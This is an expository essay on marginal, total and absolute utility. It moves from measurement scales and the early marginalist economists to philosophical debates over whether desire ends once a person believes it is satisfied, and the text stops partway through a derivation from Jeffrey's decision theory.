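# Marginal and absolute utility: is there a stable number behind our desires?

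## What are total, marginal and absolute utility?

People mostly want what they lack. Someone who has just drunk enough water does not want another glass, but would give up almost anything before losing all access to water. Economists and decision theorists describe both attitudes in terms of utility, a number that represents how highly an agent ranks a thing, and they distinguish the utility of a whole supply from the utility of one more unit. It is much harder to determine whether people have anything like such a number in them that stays fixed from one day to the next, and several terms must be defined before anyone can answer that question.

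### Preference and utility

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because the ranking belongs to an agent, either a person or a group, so an impersonal verdict that X is better than Y is not a preference. It is comparative because it takes two items, whereas "good" or "is desired" applies to one. It can be true both that the water drinker does not want water, which is a claim about one item, and that she would rather lose her car than her water supply, which compares two. An agent who finds two options equally good is indifferent between them.

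The options need a fuller description than everyday speech gives them. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a book chapter on economists' models of choice, gives the example that nobody can sensibly rank "a cup of coffee" against "a bottle of beer" without knowing the hour, the meal and the weather. A person can rank options such as coffee with cereal at seven in the morning or beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. The chapter borrows the economist Kenneth Arrow's rule that the description must include "everything that matters to the agent". At the limit, this gives a world state, a description of the world that leaves nothing relevant open. "A glass of water" is then shorthand for the world as it is, with this person, as thirsty as she is now, drinking one.

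A utility function assigns each option or state a number, with higher numbers for preferred ones. The chapter shows how to make one with a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes down her options, puts the ones she prefers in higher rows, and lets options share a row if she is indifferent between them. Her preferences must be complete (for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent), or some option will have no row. They must also be transitive (if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z), or some option will need two rows. Any numbering that gives higher rows higher numbers is then a utility function for Jill.

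On this definition, when economists call Jill a utility maximiser, they mean only that she ranks no feasible option above the one she chooses. She takes the banana and leaves the apple because she prefers the banana, but she doesn't prefer it because it has more utility in it. Utility in this sense is neither pleasure nor usefulness, and nobody seeks it or stores it up. Some writers have meant much more by the word, but a utility function doesn't require any of those further meanings.

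### Total and marginal utility

Suppose a person can have zero to five glasses of water in a day, while everything else in her life stays the same. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Glasses | Total utility | Marginal utility of the last glass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 19 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |

Total utility is the number for a whole holding or state; another word for it is the level. Marginal utility is the change in total utility from one more unit, given what the agent already has. If U(n) is the total utility of n glasses, the marginal utility of the nth glass is

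U(n) − U(n − 1)

so the third glass adds 19 − 16 = 3. The marginal utilities also add back up to the total: 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 20, given a starting level of 0 for no water at all. For goods that come in continuous amounts, economists replace the subtraction with a derivative, dU/dx, which is the slope of total utility at the amount the person already holds.

Satiation is the point at which one more unit adds nothing to total utility. In the schedule, this happens at four glasses, because a fifth would add zero. Losing any of the four would still lower total utility. A person with four glasses would lose 1 unit of utility if someone took one glass away, 4 if they took two, 10 if they took three, and the full 20 if they took all four. The same schedule therefore fits both her indifference to a fifth glass and her alarm at the thought of having none.

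Marginal utility is a property of a step from one amount to another, not of a particular glass, since the five glasses are identical and any of them could be the last. It depends on where the step starts and how big the unit is. If the unit were a four-glass jug, the marginal utility of the first unit would be 20. The table covers a single day, so a person who faces losing her water permanently faces a much larger step than any shown there.

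### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The schedule seems to contain much more than a ranking. The first glass appears to add ten times as much utility as the fourth, and four glasses appear to be twice as good as one. Whether these comparisons mean anything depends on the kind of scale the numbers form.

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) defined measurement broadly, as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. He then sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without making them less useful. He sorted them this way because, according to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), he wanted researchers to rely only on results that stay the same when they switch between equally legitimate sets of numbers, such as lengths in inches and in centimetres.

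On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. In a race, for example, the first three runners are numbered 1, 2 and 3 whether the winner led by a minute or an inch. Renumbering them 1, 5 and 90 would lose no information, since any change that keeps the order is allowed.

On an interval scale, ratios of differences have meaning too. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, just as 68 is not twice 50, because the zero on each scale is a convention. Narens (1981) states the general rule that multiplying one proper assignment of numbers by a positive number and adding any constant gives all the others.

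On a ratio scale, ratios of levels are also meaningful. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whether we measure in metres or feet, and a measurement of zero means no length. The only permissible way to change the scale is to multiply every value by a positive constant.

Stevens ended with a test for telling the scales apart. If one can add a constant and the numbers still do their job, the scale is not a ratio scale. If one can square them and they still do their job, it is not even an interval scale. The water schedule can go through the same treatment:

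| Glasses | Original | Doubled | Doubled, plus 30 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 62 | 256 |
| 3 | 19 | 38 | 68 | 361 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 400 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 400 |

All four versions rank the holdings identically, so if utility is only ordinal, they are equally good. The steady fall in marginal utility then depends on the original choice of numbers. In the squared version, the second glass adds 156 and the first only 100. Any numbering that keeps the ranking also keeps the sign of each increment, so the first four glasses always add something and the fifth adds nothing. An ordinal scale can therefore express satiation, but not the claim that each glass adds less than the one before.

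If utility forms an interval scale, we can add 30 to every total but cannot square the totals. Adding 30 leaves the marginal utilities at 20, 12, 6, 2 and 0, so the first glass still adds ten times as much as the fourth. But four glasses now have a total utility of 70 and one glass has 50, so four glasses are no longer "twice as good" as one. That comparison holds only on a ratio scale, which also rules out adding 30.

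A change in a quantity can have a true zero even when the quantity itself has none. Stevens pointed out that calendar dates form an interval scale, while periods of time form a ratio scale. A wait of zero days is the same on every calendar, whatever date the calendar starts from. Similarly, if the fifth glass adds no utility, that remains true wherever one puts the zero for total utility. The definitions don't settle which type of scale an agent's preferences can support, which is a matter for theorems about choice.

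### Three meanings of "absolute"

An absolute utility is a utility level that someone takes to be real in itself. Someone who believes in absolute utility could mean any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

One sense of "absolute" is that whole states have numbers, not only the steps between them. Total utility is absolute in this sense. Any utility function over world states provides it, even an ordinal one.

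Another is that the scale has a natural zero, as length does. Some state would then have zero utility no matter who assigned the numbers. The 0 in the water schedule is only a convenient label for a day without water.

The remaining claim is that the number is stable over time and context. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* lists stability among the assumptions economists make in addition to completeness and transitivity. Under this assumption, preferences change only infrequently and depend on the states of affairs themselves, not on the setting or wording of the choice. Jill's list could be complete and transitive on both Monday and Tuesday but differ between the two days.

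Changes in thirst alone do not make a utility function unstable. A glass of water adds 10 for a person who has had none and 0 for a person who has had four, and both figures come from the same schedule. The function is unstable only if the schedule itself changes, say to 0, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 the next day, with nothing relevant different about the person or her surroundings.

Much then depends on what counts as "relevant". The chapter describes Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as two different states, his preferences no longer form a circle, and he looks perfectly consistent. The same redescription would turn any change of mind into a change of state. The chapter cites a remedy from the philosopher John Broome, who would treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer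 one to the other. Without some such limit, everybody's utilities would be stable by definition, and saying so would tell us nothing.

A yes to one of the three claims does not settle the others:

- Jill's list gives a number to every state on it, but it has no natural zero, and she may write a new one tomorrow.
- A woman who has ranked tea above coffee and coffee above milk all her life, in every setting, has a stable ranking. Nothing in it fixes a zero, or even the size of the gaps.
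- The length of a shadow has a natural zero and changes all day. A utility could do the same.
- An agent might respond only to changes, and always in the same way: +3 for gaining a certain glass, −5 for losing it, 0 for no change. These responses are stable and have a natural zero. Yet a gain followed by a loss brings the agent back to the state it started from with a sum of −2, so no number for that state can be behind them.

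The last case shows that increments can be differences between levels only if they sum to zero over every sequence of changes that ends where it started. They do in the water schedule, where gaining the fourth glass adds 1 and losing it subtracts 1.

### Occurrent desire and standing valuation

Utility numbers rank states, whereas wanting is a condition of somebody's mind, and people use the word for two conditions. An occurrent desire is a felt or active want at a given moment. A standing valuation is a lasting disposition to favour something, whether or not the person now feels it as a want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) draws nearly the same line. Nora, who desires tea, keeps thinking of tea and will probably make herself a cup. Ben has desired new skates for two or three months, and for most of that time the desire has stayed at the back of his mind. (The encyclopedia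 calls a desire "standing" only while it is idle. A standing valuation, as the term is used here, is still there when it produces an active want.)

A person can have an occurrent desire without acting on it, as when she longs for bed while she gets up and makes breakfast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the desire can also be unconscious. Someone who would like a new inkstand may handle the old one clumsily without noticing why. Some philosophers disagree and hold that every occurrent desire is part of conscious life. Others hold that only occurrent desires are real desires, and that standing ones are mere dispositions to produce them. The encyclopedia offers a counterexample in which Nora is delighted when a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen catches her eye. The ordinary explanation is that she already wanted to try new teas. The term "standing valuation" avoids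 this dispute, since both sides accept the lasting disposition and disagree about whether to call it a desire.

The strength of a felt want can change while the valuation behind it does not. A parent may be readier to do something for a child when alert and cheerful than when sleepy and low, but it would be odd to conclude that the parent cares less about the child's welfare when tired. The same phrase can also describe wants with different objects. "Nora desires tea" might mean that she wants to drink some soon, to drink some one day, or merely to possess it. "Wanting water" is ambiguous in the same way. The person who has drunk her fill has no occurrent desire for a glass now, but she still strongly values having water to drink in the years ahead.

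Marginal utility is a difference between two levels of utility, so it is distinct from both of these conditions. A sleeper who has drunk nothing all day has no active want for water, though a first glass would add 10 to her utility. Someone who has drunk four glasses may crave a fifth out of habit, though she ranks five no higher than four. Anyone who explains felt wants by marginal utility therefore has to add a claim about how minds respond to such differences.

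## Why does a satisfied want produce no desire?

The economists who introduced marginal utility claimed that people's desires respond to it. The English economist Alfred Marshall wrote in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that utility is "correlative to Desire or Want". On this view, how strongly someone wants another glass of water depends on what that glass would add to what she already has. If it would add nothing, she does not want it, however much she needs water in general.

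### What the next unit adds

Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a Prussian civil servant, worked out the idea in an 1854 treatise that almost nobody read. According to HET Website's *Hermann Heinrich Gossen*, his first law is that a pleasure shrinks as we keep satisfying it without interruption, until we are sated. Gossen ordered all copies destroyed shortly before he died in 1858, and economists learned of the book's contents only after a philosophy professor found a copy in the British Museum in 1878. By then William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras had each independently arrived at the same theory.

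In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), Jevons asks the reader to divide a day's food into ten equal parts. A person who loses one tenth suffers little. Losing a second makes him feel the want distinctly, losing a third does him real harm, and further losses bring him to the verge of starvation. The tenths are all the same size, so the utility of food can't be proportional to its quantity. Jevons therefore distinguishes the total utility of the food from its "final degree of utility", his name for the slope of total utility, dU/dx, at the amount a person already has. In *Natural Value* (1889), the Austrian economist Friedrich Wieser claims credit for the term now used, "marginal utility".

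Jevons thought that earlier economists were puzzled by how little people care about some of the most useful things because they had confused total utility with the final degree of utility. We get an almost infinite utility from water every day, he wrote, but we usually have so much of it that its final degree of utility is close to zero. Menger describes the same decline with food in *Principles of Economics* (1871). The first portions keep a person alive and the next keep him healthy. After that he eats for a pleasure that gets weaker, until he is indifferent to more food. Beyond that point, eating more causes him pain and finally endangers his life.

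### Water and diamonds

People die without water, but it costs almost nothing, while diamonds are mostly ornaments and cost a great deal. This puzzle, usually named after Adam Smith, seemed to show that value can't come from usefulness. Wieser lists several similar facts, including that iron is more useful than gold but worth less, and that the Dutch East India Company once destroyed part of its produce so that the rest would be worth more than the whole had been.

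The puzzle disappears once we look at the choices people face. They choose between a bit more water and a diamond, given how much of each they already have, rather than between all the world's water and all its diamonds. Suppose one person's marginal utilities are as follows.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallon of water a day | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 1,245 |
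| Diamond | 60 | 30 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 117 |

If she has four gallons of water a day and no diamonds, a fifth gallon would add nothing and a diamond would add 60. She would pay for the diamond but not the gallon, even though her water has a total utility of 1,245. If she were in a desert with the same schedule, five diamonds and no water, she would gain 1,000 from the first gallon and would trade all five diamonds for it.

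However, the high price of diamonds does not show that they do more good at the margin than bread does. Marshall points out that a price measures marginal utility only for each buyer separately. If a rich man and a poor man are each just willing to pay twopence for a ride, the ride has more utility for the poor man, because twopence means more to him.

### Dividing a budget between two wants

Most people can't afford everything they want. Gossen's second law describes how they should divide their money. He first stated it for time. Someone without enough time to enjoy every pleasure fully should enjoy each in part, and stop when all of them have fallen to the same strength. With money, prices matter too. Suppose bread costs 1 shilling a loaf, tea costs 2 shillings a packet, and a buyer has 12 shillings.

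| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility added by a loaf | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Utility added by a packet of tea | 36 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| The same for tea, per shilling | 18 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Say she starts with six loaves and three packets, which gives her 63 + 84 = 147. Her last shilling on bread brought her 2, while her last packet of tea brought her 10 per shilling. If she moves two shillings from bread to tea, she loses the fifth and sixth loaves (5 + 2 = 7) and gains a fourth packet (16), so her total rises to 156. She now has four loaves and four packets. Moving another two shillings to tea would cost her 20 and gain her 8, and moving two back would cost her 16 and gain her 7. She stops here, where the marginal utility of each good divided by its price is the same:

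8 ÷ 1 = 16 ÷ 2

The general rule is MU₁/p₁ = MU₂/p₂, where MU is marginal utility and p is price. A packet of tea has twice the marginal utility of a loaf, but it also costs twice as much. Her total utility also differs between the two goods, at 100 from tea and 56 from bread.

The rule matters for desire because it describes which wants remain unsatisfied. Another loaf would bring her 5 per shilling and another packet 4, so neither remaining want is much stronger than the other. If one were, she would already have shifted money towards it. Menger gives the example of a man whose need for food starts at an importance of 10 and whose need for tobacco starts at 6. At first he wants only food. Once he has eaten enough that the next portion has an importance of only 6, he starts to want tobacco too, and from then on he tries to keep the two in balance. A man who has eaten well can therefore want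 a smoke more than he wants food, even though food is far more important to him overall.

Wieser objected that exact equality is unusual, because wants fade unevenly. He imagines one want that falls from 100 to 90, 80, 10 and 0, and another that falls from 20 to 14, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Someone who can afford five units at equal prices should take three of the first good (100, 90, 80) and two of the second (20, 14). The last units add unequal amounts, 80 and 14, but no switch would help, because a fourth unit of the first good adds only 10 and a third unit of the second adds only 5. Wieser's own rule is that people should extend each use as far as they can without giving up something better elsewhere. This rule becomes Gossen's equation when goods come in very small amounts and wants fade smoothly.

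### Satiation, abundance and wants that return

A marginal utility of zero can arise in several ways, and they are easy to confuse.

The person with four glasses of water has reached satiation, though she would still mind slightly if someone took one. McCulloch (1977), in *The Austrian Theory of the Marginal Use*, distinguishes the inner marginal use, which is what the last unit does for its owner, from the outer marginal use, which is what one more unit would do. At exactly four glasses, there is still an inner marginal use but no outer one.

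With air, even the inner marginal use is missing. A person standing in a field needs every breath, but she has far more air than she can breathe, so she gains nothing from an extra roomful and loses nothing if a roomful goes away. HET Website gives a third law, which Friedrich Hayek later credited to Gossen: a good has positive marginal utility only if there is less of it than people need for satiation. Wieser observes that people use such abundant goods without thinking about them, and that even a frugal household does not try to save them.

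Food is different again, because the want comes back. Someone who has just had dinner would gain nothing from a second one, but by the next evening dinner will matter a great deal to her, even though her tastes haven't changed. Wieser explains this by distinguishing the want as a whole from the particular sensations of it. The want for food lasts as long as a person is healthy, and satisfying it keeps it strong. Each bout of hunger is short and ends with a meal. Gossen's first law applies to each bout, which is why it includes the words "without interruption".

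To calculate marginal utility for a recurring want such as hunger, we have to specify when the good will be used. For someone who has just eaten, dinner now adds 0 and dinner tomorrow might add 10. This is why people with full stomachs still buy groceries, and why Jevons makes an exception for later use when he claims that people eventually stop desiring more suits of clothes. Between meals, the diner still values food without desiring it at that moment. Some wants don't lapse in this way. The body needs warmth all the time, and Wieser notes that people intensely desire the fuel and clothing that keep them at the minimum temperature, care much less about extra heat, and eventually dislike it.

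Abundance, satiation and recurring wants often occur together. Tap water is abundant, and someone who has just drunk a lot of it is satiated but will be thirsty again by bedtime.

### What happens when the supply is under threat

When a drought cuts the supply of water, Jevons says, "we begin to feel the higher degrees of utility". People have the same need for water as before, but the shortage puts them back on a part of the utility schedule that they normally have no reason to think about.

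Marshall's example of a tea buyer puts a figure on this. At 24 pence a pound, the man buys ten pounds of tea a year. He would pay 28 pence for the ninth pound, 33 for the eighth, 40 for the seventh and 50 for the sixth, and he might pay 120 pence for a single pound if he could otherwise have none. If a shortage takes four pounds of tea from him, he loses tea for which he would have paid 40 + 33 + 28 + 24 = 125 pence, although it cost 96 pence in the shop. (This assumes that money is worth the same to him throughout.) Nobody could work out these amounts from the shop price, because it equals what he would pay for the tenth pound only.

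When a person has only one unit of something, its marginal and total utility are the same. Menger imagines a short-sighted man stranded on an island with a single pair of glasses. Without them he can't see clearly, so they are as important to him as clear sight itself. A second pair would make the first much less important, without making clear sight matter any less.

Jevons thought economists could mostly do without total utility. A very rich man, he says, may be unable to state his whole wealth and still keep exact accounts of what comes in and what goes out. Similarly, we can know what a bit more food would add to someone's enjoyment without knowing their total enjoyment. Jevons's own totals are also hard to use. He treats the total utility of food as infinite because food keeps us alive, but by the same reasoning the total for water is infinite too, and two infinite totals can't show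 which loss a person would rather suffer. This problem didn't affect his economics because ordinary buying and selling involves the later, less important units.

### The Austrian version: the least important use

Jevons started from the pleasure that goods give, while Menger and his followers in Vienna started from the uses that people have for them. Menger's example is an isolated farmer with more than two hundred bushels of wheat. Some of it will keep his family alive until the next harvest, some will keep them healthy, and some is for seed. He uses the rest to make beer and whiskey, to fatten cattle and, last of all, to feed pets. These uses differ enormously in importance, but the bushels are identical, so one bushel can't be worth more to him than another.

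In McCulloch's restatement of the Austrian answer, a bushel of wheat is worth whatever use depends on it. If a farmer had one bushel fewer, he would still feed his family as before but stop feeding his pets. Every bushel, including the one that will become tomorrow's bread, is therefore worth only as much as feeding the pets. Wieser called this least important use the *Grenznutzen*, which English writers translated as "marginal utility", though McCulloch prefers "marginal use". If the farmer had enough wheat for every use he has for it, another bushel would have no use, so he would have no reason to want it.

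The farmer only needs to rank the uses by importance, not by which comes first in time. He has to know which one he would give up first, but not how much better the others are. McCulloch cites a hunter with two loaves who may well give one to his dog before he eats any of the other. If he had only one loaf, he would eat it himself.

McCulloch found that the early Austrians relied on two unstated assumptions. The first is that people rank whole sets of wants, because someone with two units has to choose a pair of uses. The second is that wants common to two sets don't affect which set is better. The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose a man has a wheelbarrow and a bicycle, both missing their wheels, and the same wheel fits both. With one wheel, he mends the barrow. With two, he may prefer to mend the bicycle and leave the barrow broken. The second wheel then matters more to him than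 the first did, and the rule that he serves the most important single use first no longer holds.

If both assumptions hold, the marginal use always becomes less important as the supply grows. The Austrians judge its importance by the rank of the want that the last unit serves, rather than by the difference between two totals. In one of McCulloch's examples, a good can satisfy four wants, and he ranks all sixteen combinations of them from 0 to 15. Taken by themselves, the wants served by the first to fourth units have places 5, 3, 2 and 1, and they stay in that order however we renumber the ranking. One unit takes its owner to place 5, two to 11, three to 14 and four to 15, so if we subtracted these places from each other, the second unit would seem to add more than the first (6 against 5).

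### Does this explain the missing desire?

"She doesn't want the glass because its marginal utility is zero" might be an empty statement. If marginal utility is only a name for the strength of her desire, the statement means that she doesn't want the glass because she doesn't want it.

Jevons avoids circularity by treating utility as what a thing adds to a person's happiness. On his account, the drinker doesn't want the glass because it would give her no pleasure and spare her no pain. That could be false, since people sometimes crave things that do nothing for them. Marshall wrote that if we could measure minds directly, we would need separate accounts of desires and satisfactions, and that these might differ considerably, since some desires come from impulse or habit and others rest on expectations that never come true. Because he could measure neither, he used the price a person will pay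 to stand for both. This is reasonable for most purchases, but it means we can't use prices to test whether the missing desire and the missing benefit go together, as Jevons's explanation claims.

Even if utility means only strength of desire, the theory still makes testable predictions, because a single schedule has to fit a person's indifference to more, her reactions to losing a little and to losing a lot, and the way she divides her money. Someone who knows the farmer's ranking can predict what he will give up after a bad harvest and what he will bring back first after a good one. The prediction would be wrong if he let his children go hungry to keep making whiskey.

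Marshall protects the law of diminishing utility with a condition that weakens this test a little. People who hear good music often want more of it, and drunkenness also grows with habit. He argues that these are not exceptions because the law applies only while a person's character and tastes stay the same, and here they have changed. That is fair when there is separate evidence of the change. Without it, a defender of the law could explain away any growing desire by saying that the person has changed.

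In 1908 the economist Lujo Brentano proposed that a want fades when a person satisfies it because of a law of sensation. The physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber had found that people notice an added weight only if it is a large enough fraction of the weight they are already holding. Gustav Fechner later held that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. These two laws are often called the "Weber–Fechner law", though Algom argues in *The Weber–Fechner Law* (2021) that they are logically independent. Brentano treated marginal utility as an application of the combined law, with goods or money as the stimulus and satisfaction as the sensation.

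The sociologist Max Weber (not the physiologist Weber) rejected the proposal in a review of Brentano, translated into Russian as *Теория предельной полезности и «основной психофизический закон»* (Weber, 1908). He works through what the analogy would imply. If a person holding 6 lots (a lot was roughly half an ounce) can just feel an extra fifth of a lot, then with 12 lots he needs an extra two fifths. For money, this would mean that someone with 1,000 marks enjoys a gain of 100 as much as he would enjoy a gain of 100,000 if he had a million. Weber was willing to suppose this was true, because he thought it had no bearing on economics.

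One of his reasons was that psychology and economics trace causes in opposite directions. The psychologist starts with an outside stimulus and asks what sensation it produces, while the economist starts with a want, a complicated mixture of feelings, memories and aims, and asks what the person will do about it. Weber also doubted that wants follow any one curve. Some stop abruptly, some turn negative and some fade without ever reaching zero, and he invites the reader to test the logarithm on Tiffany vases, toilet paper, smoked sausage and editions of the classics. The slope of a logarithm also shrinks without ever reaching zero, so Fechner's law, even if it held for goods, could explain why the desire for another glass of water weakens but not why it stops.

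Weber thought that marginal utility theory needed only three facts of everyday experience. First, people have wants they can satisfy only with scarce goods or labour. Second, as they consume more, most of their wants become satiated, and others then seem more urgent. Third, people can plan to some extent, so they divide what they have according to how important each want is. In economic theory, he wrote, "we stand entirely on our own feet" (quoted in English in Csontos 1998). The theory treats people as if they ran their lives like a business with careful accounts, which Weber regarded as a useful fiction rather than a finding about their minds.

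Weber's argument shows that economists don't need a law of sensation, but such a law can still be useful to them. Sinn (1985), in *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory*, used the physiologist's law to derive a hypothesis about gambling, namely that a short-sighted but otherwise rational person is equally cautious about risking a given fraction of his wealth whether he is rich or poor. Weber's three facts are too general to yield a hypothesis this specific.

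Weber also assumes satiation itself, so he doesn't explain it. He would reply that everyone can observe satiation, and that the theory is meant to organise it by working out what people with fading wants will buy, exchange and give up. In *Epistemological Problems of Economics*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises denied that the law rests on observation. He derived it by reflecting on what it is to act: people choose between particular units of goods, not whole classes of them, and they turn to other wants before they have fully satisfied the first.

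Reflection of this kind may establish that anyone who ranks his uses will serve the higher ones first, but it can't establish that the list of uses ends, which satiation requires. Jevons and Wieser disagreed about whether it does. Jevons thought that simple bodily wants can be fully satisfied, but that there is hardly any limit to the desire for objects of taste, science or curiosity. Wieser thought that these desires only look limitless because their objects keep changing. He says that each new book makes a collector keener to own the next one, but that the collector will probably not want a second copy of a book he already has.

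## Can someone want what they know they already have?

A person who has just drunk four glasses of water doesn't want a fifth, because it would add nothing. Many philosophers have made the stronger claim that she can't want the water she has already drunk either, because nobody can want what they know they have. The claim applies even when someone has only one of something they need. Menger's man on the island would be nearly helpless without his only pair of glasses, but if these philosophers are right, he can't want them while he knows he is wearing them.

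### The death-of-desire principle

In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates says that anyone who desires something "desires that which he has not already". *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), a paper on how a rational person's desires depend on her beliefs, interprets this to mean that the desire for a thing becomes neutral once someone gets it, not that people should wish they lacked what they have.

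Lauria (2017), in *The ‘Guise of the Ought-to-Be’*, calls the modern version the "death of desire principle", according to which a desire that P ends once the person believes that P. He gives the example of Sam, who wants to see Niagara Falls. Mary takes him there, and she is baffled when Sam says, while looking at the Falls, that he wants to see them. Sam might want to go on seeing the Falls, but that is a different desire, and he seems unable to have the original one while he knows that he is seeing them.

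In this version, believing you have something ends your desire for it, whether or not you actually have it. A woman who has inherited a house but hasn't heard about it yet can still want to own one. A man who wrongly believes he has won a competition no longer wants to win it.

Lauria finds the principle in Aquinas, Descartes, Hobbes, Locke and Sartre. *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna 2017), the collection that contains his chapter, lists it among the "dogmas" about desire that philosophers rarely examine. Lauria thinks giving it up would create problems, because similar principles seem to hold for other states of mind that aim at changing the world. For example, it is just as odd to intend to post a letter that you believe you have already posted.

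Lauria uses the principle to test theories of desire. On one popular theory, to desire something is to evaluate it positively. But people go on evaluating things positively after they get them, and some evaluations require believing that they have them. Nobody can be happy that Mary is on their side without believing that she is. Defenders of the theory could reply that desire is a special kind of evaluation that ends with belief, but Lauria thinks this is ad hoc unless they can explain why it ends. Another theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, faces the same difficulty. It holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so. Sam takes this pleasure in front of the Falls, so on that theory he still desires to see them.

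The most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. This seems to fit the principle well, since people don't try to bring about what they think is already the case. Lauria's counterexample is Othello, who has just had a gin and tonic and believes he can travel back in time. He may still be disposed to go back and have that very drink, but according to Lauria, he no longer desires it, because he believes he has had it. This is weak evidence, because few people have firm intuitions about what time travellers want, and a defender of the action theory could say that Othello still wants the drink.

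Lauria's own theory is that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. He argues that norms lapse when someone meets them. It sounds wrong to say "Sam ought to answer this question now, and he has answered it". If a desire presents its object as a norm does, we would expect the desire to lapse too.

Lauria admits there are apparent exceptions. Someone can want to treat other people with respect while believing she already does. He replies that the norm of respecting people also persists when people follow it, so his theory still fits. This reply protects the theory but weakens his test, because a theory that fits both desires that end and desires that persist gets little support from the fact that some of them end.

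### Aversion to pain

Aversion to pain, a more common attitude, is also a problem for the principle. People who know they are free of pain are still averse to it. Their aversion looks like a desire not to be in pain, and they believe this desire is already satisfied. If satisfied desires ended, people would be averse to pain only while they were in pain.

One reply is that a person who is free of pain really wants to stay that way, which she can't be sure of. Lauria similarly says that Sam may want to continue seeing the Falls. This reply explains why people ask for an anaesthetic before the dentist starts drilling. But suppose she is certain that she will be free of pain for the next hour. She takes no precautions and doesn't think about it. If asked whether she would rather spend the hour in pain or without it, she would still answer at once, and she would give the same answer as when she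 had toothache.

A better reply separates occurrent (active) desires from standing valuations. Someone who is free of pain and sure of it has no occurrent desire to be without pain, but her standing valuation hasn't changed. On this reply, the principle applies only to occurrent desires, and "aversion to pain" usually names the standing valuation.

Graham Oddie, in Lauria and Deonna's collection, reaches a similar solution while defending the theory that desires are appearances of value. He says that in the broadest sense of "desire", to desire S is simply to prefer S to not-S. He imagines Héloïse, who is unsure whether God exists but strongly prefers that he does, so she hopes. When she reads an argument that convinces her God exists, she is deeply satisfied, and when a later one convinces her he doesn't, she is frustrated. Her preference stays the same throughout while her beliefs change.

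Oddie calls the state she starts in a "prospective" desire, which combines a preference for S with uncertainty about S. It ends when she becomes certain, because uncertainty is part of its definition. Oddie can therefore answer Lauria's charge that the evaluative theory can't explain why desires end. Her evaluation remains, but her belief changes, and we stop using the word "want" for the new combination. This answer is partly a matter of definition, but it explains both why Sam's remark sounds odd and why he would be upset if someone led him away from the Falls.

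Oddie also shows that the answer depends heavily on how we describe the object of a desire. He imagines Hillary Clinton winning the 2016 US presidential election. She no longer wants to *become* the first woman president, since nobody can do that twice, but she could quite naturally say that she is now what she most wants to be. He also quotes a haiku in which the poet Bashō, already in Kyoto, longs for Kyoto, though he concedes that the poem may be striking because such longing seems impossible.

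Even for occurrent desires, it isn't clear whether a want ends when someone has the thing or when they are sure of getting it. A hungry man whose dinner will certainly arrive at eight still wants it at seven. This fits Socrates' account in the *Symposium*, where he also describes the object of desire as "future and not present". If certainty ends desires, however, the man should have stopped wanting his dinner when he became sure of it. One could say that he really wants to be eating now, but that explanation doesn't work for a traveller who is looking forward to a holiday in June and has no wish to leave today. Nobody can be completely sure of a dinner or a holiday, but it is hard to believe that these wants depend on the last trace of doubt.

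### Jeffrey's exact version

The certainty version is a theorem in the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of rational choice. "One who believes that a proposition is true cannot desire that it be true", he wrote in *The Logic of Decision*.

Jeffrey gives numbers to propositions. A proposition is a claim that could be true or false, such as "the taps will run today", and we can think of it as the set of all world states in which it is true. Its desirability, written Des, is how good it would be if true, averaged over the ways in which it could be true, with more weight on the likelier ways. The rule for taking the average is the desirability axiom. If A and B can't both be true, and at least one of them has some chance of being true, then

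Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)]

where P is the agent's degree of belief. Suppose a letter contains either a cheque, with a desirability of 12, or a bill, with a desirability of −4. If the agent thinks a cheque is three times as likely as a bill, the proposition that a letter has come has a desirability of (3 × 12 − 4) ÷ 4 = 8. If she thinks a bill is three times as likely, the figure is (12 − 3 × 4) ÷ 4 = 0.

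Desirability therefore mixes what someone values with what she believes. In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz separates the two by looking at single world states. A world state can come true in only one way, so its desirability doesn't depend on how likely she thinks different ways of its coming true are. He calls the desirabilities of world states the agent's "basic values".

Jeffrey also set the desirability of a tautology at 0 by convention. A tautology is a proposition that is true whatever happens, such as "the taps will run today or they won't". The statistician Leonard Savage had suggested to him that desirability measures "news value", or how much the agent would welcome learning that a proposition is true. A tautology is not news, so 0 is a natural choice.

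The theorem takes one more step. A and not-A cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to 1. If we put them into the axiom, we get

P(A) × Des(A) + P(not-A) × Des(not-A) = 0

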